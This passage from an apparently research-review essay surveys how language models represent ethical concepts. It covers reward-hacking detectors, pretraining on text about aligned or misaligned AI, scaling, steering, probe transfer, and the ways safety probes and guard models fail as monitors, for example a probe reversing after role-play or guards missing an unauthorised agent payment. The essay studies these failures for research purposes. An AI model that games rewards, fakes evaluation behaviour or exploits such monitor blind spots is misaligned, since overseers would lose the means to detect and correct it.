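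The high rate of hacking also makes detectors harder to assess. Where models hack in 96% of attempts, a detector that always reports hacking is right 96% of the time. Almost any feature of these tasks, including the model's recognition that it is in an evaluation, will accompany reward hacking. Goodfire's definition increases this overlap because it includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. It also includes reproducing a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, which a model might not represent as cheating at all.

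Pairs with the same action and a different permission would make a stricter test:

| Action | Allowed | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the answer key | To mark other people's work | To copy the answers |
| Writes code that returns a fixed list | The specification asks for that list | The program should compute the answers |
| Changes a test | The user asked for the test to be corrected | The model wants its own code to pass |

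If the signal separated these pairs and also worked on stories about card games or tax returns, it would be reasonable to call it a concept of cheating. It would meet the use test only if steering against it reduced cheating without making the model worse at honest work.

Goodfire's findings so far are good evidence of a useful warning signal and suggestive evidence of a concept of cheating. They don't show where the concept came from, because all three models had finished training. A concept of cheating would help a model predict ordinary text about exams, sport and marriage, so it probably exists before reinforcement learning, which may then teach the model that cheating earns reward. Applying the frozen direction to checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would test this. Goodfire also raises the possibility that rewarding hacks pushes a model towards a general "cheater"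 persona. That would be the same kind of generalisation as emergent misalignment, but caused by rewards instead of bad examples.

### Pretraining on text about AI

If an assistant draws on characters from its pretraining text, changing how that text portrays AI should change the assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on ordinary text filtered with a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

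Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios, on matters such as deception, flattery and avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents about situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but none for the scenarios drawn from a textbook.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
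|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the positive documents is large and carries over to the textbook questions. The evidence that negative documents do harm is much weaker. Each question has two options and is asked in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean only that the model's preference for the aligned action weakened, rather than that it came to prefer misbehaving. There was no rise on the textbook questions.

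Part of the difference remained after post-training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, with about 176,000 safety examples in total. Given a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Toxicity was also easier to train away in the models trained on 4chan.

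Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of base training, gave most of the benefit. This makes the method practical and means that the assistant's character does not have to form gradually throughout pretraining.

These experiments measure behaviour, not representations. The positive documents describe an AI that faces a choice, takes the aligned option and explains why it avoided the other, which is very similar to the behaviour tested by the questions. A model could learn that an "AI assistant" picks the safe option on such questions while its directions for malice or deceit stay unchanged. It could also keep the same set of characters but associate the assistant with a different one. Extracting persona vectors from all four models would show whether the documents changed how the models represent the traits. Fine-tuning each model on the same bad medical advice would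 then test whether starting with a better-behaved character makes emergent misalignment less likely.

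## Model size

Developers usually release a model in several sizes. The larger ones could represent ethical concepts better because their activations are wider, which leaves room for more directions that barely overlap. They may also learn rarer patterns from the same text.

### How width limits overlap

The minimum overlap that crowding forces on N directions in M dimensions is known as the Welch bound:

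max |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The bound follows from the minimum possible sum of squared overlaps between all the directions, including each direction's overlap with itself. For N directions in M dimensions, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. At most M of the eigenvalues are non-zero and they add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/M. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the sum is at least 144/4 = 36. The directions' overlaps with themselves account for 12 of this, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 entries, an average squared overlap of at least 0.182. The largest squared overlap must be at least the average, so at least one pair overlaps by at least √0.182 ≈ 0.43.

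| Directions | Dimensions | Welch bound | Most directions that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 1 million | 2,048 | 0.022 | 2.1 million |
| 1 million | 8,192 | 0.011 | 33.6 million |

When N is much larger than M, the bound is close to 1/√M, so quadrupling the width halves it. But at 2,048 dimensions the bound is already only about 0.022.

Real models don't necessarily reach the bound. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a set of directions can meet it only if every pair overlaps equally, which is impossible for more than M(M + 1)/2 directions. In four dimensions the limit is 10, so no arrangement of 12 features can reach the bound of 0.43. The average entanglement in the toy model that Li and colleagues trained was nearly twice that. Training also doesn't favor spacing all concepts evenly, because reducing overlap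 between frequent concepts lowers prediction error more.

Liu and colleagues studied this in a small network of width M whose features varied in frequency. When the network represented all of them, roughly M²/2 features had overlaps near the bound, and rarer features overlapped more. By this estimate, a network four times as wide has room for 16 times as many well-separated features. They also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between the vectors used to score the tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, as the theory predicts.

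Ethical concepts are much harder to identify than tokens, and crowding explains little of the overlap measured between moral concerns. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between these concerns is 0.26, more than ten times the bound. If crowding were responsible, doubling the model's width should cut the cosine to about 0.18. Reblitz-Richardson made nearly this comparison with OLMo-2 7B, which is twice as wide and was trained on a comparable corpus. The geometry remained stable.

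### Rare patterns and the amount of text

Model size is hard to study in isolation because larger models usually also see more text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use a standard formula for a model's loss,

L = L₀ + A/P^0.46 + B/D^0.51

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀, A and B are constants. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to P × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when D grows in proportion to P^0.9, so a model with ten times the parameters should get about eight times as much text. It will then also have seen about eight times as many descriptions of betrayal. Merullo and colleagues found that facts tend to get a linear representation once they have appeared often enough, so a better representation in the larger model could come from the extra text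 alone.

Huang and colleagues separated the two effects. They began with a simple network that learns several tasks, each requiring several features. A feature's value is its task's frequency times its importance for that task, and a network with room for N features eventually learns the N most valuable. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's most important feature.

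They then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions, and their activations contained more of the ordering than the smaller models' did.

Small models seem to have trouble retaining what they learn about a rare task. When examples of the task appeared only once every 100 batches, larger models forgot less between those batches. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the task's direction by chance (cosine about 0.10) and interfered with it. The cosine was nearly zero in the billion-parameter model.

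If ethical concepts behave like these tasks, a small model should learn common ones, such as physical harm, and a larger model should mainly help with rare distinctions, such as whether a patient's consent was valid. This is a guess, because the tasks involve a hidden ordering of tokens, which has little in common with consent. Huang and colleagues also note that adding more examples of a task may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

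In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with matching activity in independently trained models. The number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so larger models had more matched neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons gives about four times as many matches.

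The Pythia models all trained on the same mixture and number of tokens. In larger models, the matching neurons responded more to code and mathematics, and a smaller share responded most to general prose and conversation. Most discussion of right and wrong is probably in prose and conversation, so an increase in specialised neurons doesn't necessarily mean that a model distinguishes ethical concepts more finely.

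### Wellbeing in text embeddings

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) conducted an early study of model size and an ethical concept, wellbeing. They used embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Their test used pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a pod of laundry detergent.

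Without fine-tuning any model, the researchers computed the principal components of the embeddings, the axes along which the embeddings vary most, and fitted a logistic regression to the scenarios' positions on those axes. With a single component, the regression learns little more than which end of the axis is pleasant. Even so, it ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set. The best result with 300 components was 81.8%.

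Freire and colleagues also compared model sizes within four families (DeBERTa, Sentence Transformers, GPT-3 and Cohere). With 300 principal components, accuracy never fell as models grew. With only the first component, some larger DeBERTa models did worse than smaller ones. A larger model could represent pleasantness just as well, but if its representations varied most along some other axis, the first component would not capture it. Freire and colleagues consider the trend with 300 components more representative because those results depended less on the wording of the prompt.

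This is weak evidence about model size because the comparisons did not hold the training data constant. The high score from one component is also less surprising because the scenarios were written to differ in pleasantness, which is therefore likely to be a main axis of variation. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset helps their method. The labels also leave out long-term effects, so a model could do well on this test without representing what is good for someone.

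Later work found only slightly higher accuracy on the ETHICS pleasantness comparisons in a much larger model. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained linear probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 84% on these comparisons and 95% on questions about virtues. Their prompts differed from those in the earlier study, so the gain from 81.8% to 84% is only a rough measure of the effect of model size. They also found that the probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

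Xu and colleagues suggest that small models reach a capacity limit, because probe accuracy stops rising by layer 20 in models with 4 to 7 billion parameters but keeps improving until layer 60 in Llama-3.3-70B. But much of this difference may reflect the number of layers, since layer 60 is 75% of the way through Llama's 80 layers and layer 20 is already 63% of the way through Mistral-7B's 32.

### Features across time, depth and size

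*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) tracked the same features through training, across layers and across ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the activations of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model as it read about 26,000 exam questions. Only one feature could be active for each question. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept the features whose labels reliably predicted when they were active. Several have labels about ethics, such as "Kantian Ethics Principles" and "Ethical Debates on Euthanasia".

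| Comparison | Share of features active |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 training steps of the largest model | Below 3% |
| Steps 20,000 to 30,000 | Fell by 32 percentage points |
| Steps 30,000 to 40,000 | Rose by 56 points |
| End of training | Above 99% |
| Finished models below 200 million parameters | Below 5% |
| Finished model with 410 million parameters | About 95% |

In the largest model, features from the middle layers were active mainly near the layer where the researchers had found them. Features from the earliest layers mostly disappeared in the middle layers and partly returned in the last ones.

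Sawmya and colleagues interpret the jump at 410 million parameters as a capacity requirement. Crowding can't explain the jump, because the width rises only from 768 to 1,024 numbers between the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models. For a large number of features, this lowers the Welch bound only from about 0.036 to 0.031. The larger model also has twice as many layers, which could matter more.

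A more likely explanation is that the method works badly on small models. The features come from the largest model, so the researchers had to rotate each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible before looking for the features. The way texts relate to one another in the smallest model matched the largest model poorly, with a correlation of 0.34, and this match also improved sharply at 410 million parameters. A small model could represent the same subjects in a different arrangement, and this test would count them as missing.

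The timeline has the same weakness, because directions can move during training, as the persona vectors in Olmo 3 did. Such movement is a more likely reason for the drop between steps 20,000 and 30,000 than the model forgetting a third of its subjects and then relearning them. Training a separate probe for each checkpoint and model size would avoid both problems. Another limitation is that the ethics features are about exam topics, and a model can recognise a question about euthanasia without representing whether an act is wrong.

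### When a feature is missing from the dictionary

The set of features that a sparse autoencoder learns is called its dictionary. A larger dictionary includes features for rarer concepts in the same model, so a concept missing from the dictionary may still be in the model. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but a 34-million-feature dictionary trained on it contained features for only about 60% of them.

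Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation combines a few features from a large fixed set, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. Suppose the nth most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n, and a dictionary with m features recovers the m most common concepts. Finding a concept that is 100 times rarer then takes a dictionary 100 times as large.

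They tested the theory on two embedding models, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. In dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary, so most features in a small dictionary are stable across larger dictionaries.

Dictionaries can also lack features for broad concepts. As a dictionary grows, a feature for harm might split into features for poisoning, assault and neglect. Peng and colleagues found cases in which a general feature disappeared from medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. A researcher who used only a medium-sized dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of harm.

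This matters for the moral foundations because Yu and colleagues found no clear feature for loyalty, even though their loyalty direction worked. A probe trained on labelled examples is therefore a better test of whether a model represents a concept that researchers can name in advance.

Dictionary size also complicates comparisons between models. If researchers use a larger dictionary for a larger model, they may find more concepts only because the dictionary is larger. If they use small dictionaries for both, they will mostly find common concepts, which the two models are likely to share. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched features between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found the most agreement in the middle layers. This supports the idea that models of different sizes share many concepts, but it is weak evidence about rare ones.

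### Ethical concepts at different sizes

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of size on how models represent an ethical concept by comparing models from one family trained on identical data. Sawmya and colleagues held the data constant but studied exam topics. Reblitz-Richardson studied moral concerns in two models trained on comparable but not identical data. Other researchers have found that truth directions become clearer in larger models and that the five moral foundations are separable in base models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they didn't isolate size either.

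*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared representations of emotions in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The distances between emotions in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.919. The layer that worked best was also at nearly the same relative depth, 39% in the smaller model and 38% in the larger. The paper concludes that a model's family affects its emotion geometry more than its size does. However, Meta used outputs from the larger model to train the smaller one, which could have made them more alike.

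Researchers could run a cleaner test on the Pythia models by training separate probes at each size on the minimal pairs about motives, targets, consequences and roles. If crowding matters, overlaps between unrelated concepts should halve when the width quadruples, while overlaps between related moral concerns should change much less. If size mainly helps with rare patterns, larger models should improve more on unusual wrongs, such as a doctor's breach of confidence, than on common ones, such as hitting someone.

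## What this means for steering and for probes of values

Developers mostly want a direction for an ethical concept so that they can steer a model along it or monitor the model with a probe. Both uses assume that the direction still represents the concept outside the experiment that found it, such as in a later checkpoint, with a differently worded prompt or twenty turns into a conversation.

### When steering starts to work

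*Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering throughout the pretraining of CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, because the raw checkpoints rarely gave sensible replies. For each of six emotions, they compared activations on pairs of short scenarios, one for that emotion and one for another, and used the main axis of the differences as the direction. They added this direction to the top ten layers while the model wrote a reply. ChatGPT then rated the intensity of the emotion on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

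Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and steering towards them was still weak at the end of training. Steering towards correct answers on multiple-choice tests also became effective at different points. Early in training it lowered accuracy. According to She and colleagues, it began to help at about 65% of training on one test of factual knowledge, 90% on a reading test and 98% to 99% on two sets of science questions.

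The paper relates the point in training when each emotion became steerable to how well a single direction captures that emotion. Before 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise in every layer, while after 68% it aligned strongly with the activations in the upper layers. Emotions that became steerable earlier also formed more distinct clusters. This doesn't explain why anger separates before sadness. Anger may be more common in the training text, but the test may also favour it. The published examples are replies to a user who insults the model, and an angry reply to an insult is more natural than a surprised or disgusted one.

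The exact dates are also uncertain because the researchers used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, although the size of a model's activations changes during training. An edit that suits a late checkpoint could be strong enough to make an early one produce incoherent text, which would also get a low score for anger. Scaling the edit to the size of the activations at each checkpoint would remove this problem.

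### Why a concept can be decodable but not steerable

She and her colleagues conclude that a model can represent anger well before steering works, because earlier checkpoints could write angrily when prompted to. They did not train a probe, so the gap between when a probe could decode anger and when steering works could be smaller than the one they found.

Still, there are good reasons to expect one. Suppose a researcher's estimate u of a concept's true direction v also contains an unrelated direction n:

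u = v·cos θ + n·sin θ

If the estimated direction u has a cosine of 0.2 with the concept's direction, adding 40 units of u moves the activation 8 units along the concept and 39 units along an irrelevant direction n. If the cosine is 0.8, it moves the activation 32 units along the concept and 24 along n. A probe can still work with a poor estimate if the texts hardly vary along n, because n then adds almost the same amount to every score. Steering with the same estimate still moves the activation along n, perhaps far beyond the range the model normally produces.

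Steering also requires later layers to respond to the direction. Persona vectors from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 could steer the finished assistant, so a direction can be good enough for steering before the rest of the network makes much use of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same vectors steer the early checkpoints they came from.

Even a perfect estimate has side effects if it overlaps with other directions, as loyalty does with authority in OLMo-2 1B (a cosine of 0.33). A developer can remove the overlap by steering with

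v' = v − (v · w)w

where v is the loyalty direction and w the authority direction. Adding 10 units of v' leaves the authority score unchanged and still raises the loyalty score by 10 × (1 − 0.33²) = 8.9. The price seems small, but the six moral concerns all overlap, and subtracting the other five might remove whatever makes loyalty a moral matter. Zero overlap at one layer also doesn't guarantee separate effects, since later layers can combine directions. Training can change how well steering works too, as when 4chan text in pretraining made toxicity easier to suppress.

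### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Developers regularly replace their models, and reusing the old probes would be convenient. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1.

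The training prompts came from XSTest, in which harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" share alarming words with harmful ones such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on. A second test used OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, plus 500 ordinary instructions. The table gives the base model's AUROC and how much it changed when Tsatsos applied the frozen probe to each successor.

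| Base model | XSTest, base | Distilled | Instruction-tuned | OR-Bench, base | Distilled | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

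The probes worked almost as well on the successor models as on the base models, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the two. For example, if the direction is (1, 0) in the base model and (0.87, 0.5) in its successor, it has rotated by 30 degrees. A frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate still detects 87% of the original gap between safe and unsafe prompts.

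That matters little for AUROC. If both groups of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing d′ from 2 to 1.73, as a 30-degree rotation would, lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes did even better than this. On the distilled models they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe found, compared with the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

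Distillation rotated the directions for unrelated properties by similar amounts, so a large angle between the old and new harm directions isn't evidence that training specifically changed how a model represents harm. Testing the old probe on the new model is better than inferring the probe's accuracy from the angle.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm, however, so it doesn't show how many errors the probe would make in use. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest requests caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench ones. The probes evidently respond partly to the appearance of harm. Their advantage over the best text-only classifier also shrank, from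 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench.

Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request, without a chat template. The study therefore doesn't test the position just before the answer, where Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened harmfulness probes. It also doesn't test heavy reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints had barely changed from their base models.

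### How the wording changes the result

A probe that keeps working after a model is retrained may still depend on the prompts used to build it. Noël found that directions for evaluation awareness agree poorly across wordings, and also tested how this affects comparisons between models. The experiment paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task texts identical. This gave 36 directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

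With one pair of wordings, larger models seemed more aware of being evaluated (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of model size). Changing only the contrasting wording lowered the correlation to −0.02, and another change lowered it to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within this range.

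More test questions can't fix this. Noël measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between models. With k wordings and n blocks of test questions it is

M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

With one wording and one block of questions, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, because adding questions doesn't reduce the variance that arises when different wordings favour different models. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Four models are too few for precise figures, and reliability in two other model families ranged up to 0.26. But in all three families, the variance from different wordings favouring different models was larger than the variance from different questions doing so.

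These measurements concern evaluation awareness, but researchers find many directions for ethical concepts with the same method. If a developer built a care direction from one prompt and a new model scored higher on it than an old one, the developer would have little reason to believe that the new model represents care more strongly.

### Representations that change during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the answer to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They then calculated a margin:

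margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the score for an answer to question q. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question adds −3.

The margin for new factual questions turned negative after a very short conversation in which a user announced "opposite day", asked for opposite answers, and got two examples. The margin for a separate direction trained on ethical questions also turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues point out that these directions may have tracked the expected answer, which is usually also the true or ethical one. They therefore included opposite-day prompts when training a more robust direction for facts, but did not do the same for ethics.

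The robust direction also reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it goes from describing the spiritual power of chakras to calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both as if Gemma had written the replies, then asked it new questions. The table shows how often its answers were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
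|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The probe's margins changed with the model's answers, staying positive for general facts but turning negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. This is a problem for anyone using such a probe as a monitor, because it would rate false claims about chakras as true just when the model was making them. A check on general facts would suggest that the probe was working normally.

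The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When it argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had little effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and hardly appeared in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may become more of a problem as models grow.

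The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty conversation. Adding the same direction after the chakras conversation made it answer "yes" less often. The corresponding test with consciousness showed no reversal. Developers therefore have to test steering at several points in a conversation and on the topics where it matters.

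### Probes on an agent's actions

Agents act through tools, and a harmful sequence of actions may contain no harmful words. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might use a payment tool to pay it. Developers often rely on guard models, which read a transcript and label it safe or unsafe. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested whether such models detect unsafe tool use as well as openly harmful content.

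Each pair of transcripts had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. The verdicts of three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance, though they ranked more than 70% of pairs about harmful content correctly. Yet a difference-in-means direction inside the guards ranked up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly, and one inside general-purpose models ranked up to 98% correctly. Removing the same information from a tool that the agent never used had almost no effect.

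The direction therefore responds to the tool that the agent actually used. It may detect only that a call doesn't match its description, not that the agent lacked permission to act. The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly at right angles, and neither was a reliable substitute for the other. A probe trained only on offensive text would probably miss the unauthorised payment.

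Jiao and Anderson then trained a single linear probe on six collections of agent transcripts. They measured success by macro-F1, which averages a score for finding unsafe transcripts with one for finding safe ones. The probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. When they tested the probe on each collection after leaving it out of training, the probe averaged 62.6 and the best guard model 61.1. A version on Llama-3.1-8B scored only 58.3 in that test. More elaborate probes did better, at 65.7 and 63.5, but much of the linear probe's original advantage came from training on similar transcripts.

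The probe uses activations from Qwen or Llama as that model reads the transcript, not from the agent that acted, so it can be used with agents whose activations are unavailable. But its result reflects how the model reading the transcript represents the payment, so it can't establish whether the agent itself represented the payment as wrong.

### Natural-language descriptions of activations

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text and, like a sparse autoencoder, doesn't need anyone to name a concept first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) builds each one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a description z, and the other turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the squared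 distance between h and ĥ small.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable text, so training starts from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of passages. Those summaries may influence what the descriptions mention.

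The method has already helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this.

Individual statements in the descriptions are less trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details about the text, though broad themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often right. The rate of false claims in their models stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training made descriptions better at predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.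 In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in Qwen3-8B by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded true statements. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation, not that the text describes it truthfully. Suppose a model's activation on questions about euthanasia always includes a tendency to advise against it. The description "a question about euthanasia" would then be enough to rebuild the whole activation, although it leaves out the tendency. A false description could also work if the second copy had learned which activation usually goes with it.

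Editing a description gives better evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for an odd number and a prompt that rewarded even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions to activations and steered with the difference. The model then chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but say the activation could represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward.

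### Detecting a topic and measuring a value

Finding that a model represents a moral concept is different from finding out how much weight the concept has in the model's decisions. Suppose two financial assistants decide whether to recommend a loan by calculating

score = a·b + c·r

where b is the benefit to the user, r is the revenue for the company, and a and c are the weights the assistant gives them. Each assistant recommends the loan if the score is positive. A bad loan has b = −3 and r = 2.

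| Assistant | Weight on user | Weight on revenue | Score | Recommends the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | No |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes |

Both assistants represent the harm to the user equally well, so a probe for b would give −3 in each case and could have an AUROC of 1.0. The probe would detect that the loan is bad for the user, but it wouldn't show that only the first assistant gives this harm much weight. To estimate that weight, a, researchers have to change b while keeping r fixed and measure how much the recommendation changes.

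In real models, what a model detects can also differ from what it does in response. One fine-tuned model answered most of the harmful requests that a probe still classified as harmful. Similarly, a neuron can respond to one feature and add a different one to the model's activations.

A model's values are partly a matter of what it would do in different circumstances, and an activation from one situation may contain little information about that. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, they removed the mark to test whether it had caused the mistake. Another model predicted the result from descriptions of Qwen's activation. Its accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They also cite a finding that several activation-based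 methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Building a probe for user wellbeing

Suppose a developer wants to detect when a user is doing something that is bad for them, whatever their mood. The examples should separate benefit from vocabulary as well as from mood:

| Setting | Good for the user | Bad for the user |
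|---|---|---|
| Allergy | I'm allergic to peanuts but not almonds. I've just eaten some almonds. | I'm allergic to almonds but not peanuts. I've just eaten some almonds. |
| Debt | The card charges 30% and the loan 3%. I'm putting my spare money towards the card. | The card charges 3% and the loan 30%. I'm putting my spare money towards the card. |
| Injury | The physio told me to exercise my left knee and rest my right. I'm exercising the left. | The physio told me to exercise my right knee and rest my left. I'm exercising the left. |

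The set also needs versions in which the user eats peanuts, pays off the loan or exercises the right knee. Each sentence then appears equally often in good and bad examples, so only the combination of the two sentences distinguishes good from bad. Half the copies of each message should end with "I feel great" and half with "I feel awful", which gives eight versions of each item. The developer should also vary the wording, ideally in the nine or more ways that Noël's estimate suggests.

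A word-only classifier should score 50% on these examples, but one is still worth running, along with classifiers that use pairs of words and short strings of letters, because a higher score would reveal an accidental cue. As in the test for consent, the developer should also check that the model can follow the examples by asking it directly whether each user is doing something sensible.

The developer should train one probe at the end of the user's message and another at the last token before the reply, and report them separately, because the two token positions may give different results, as with harmful requests. The developer should choose the layer using only the training settings.

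For the main test, the developer trains the probe on two settings and tests it on the third, then on realistic conversations about sleep, work or relationships. Some test messages should come late in long conversations and role-play. The probe should give similar scores to cheerful and miserable users who are doing the same thing.

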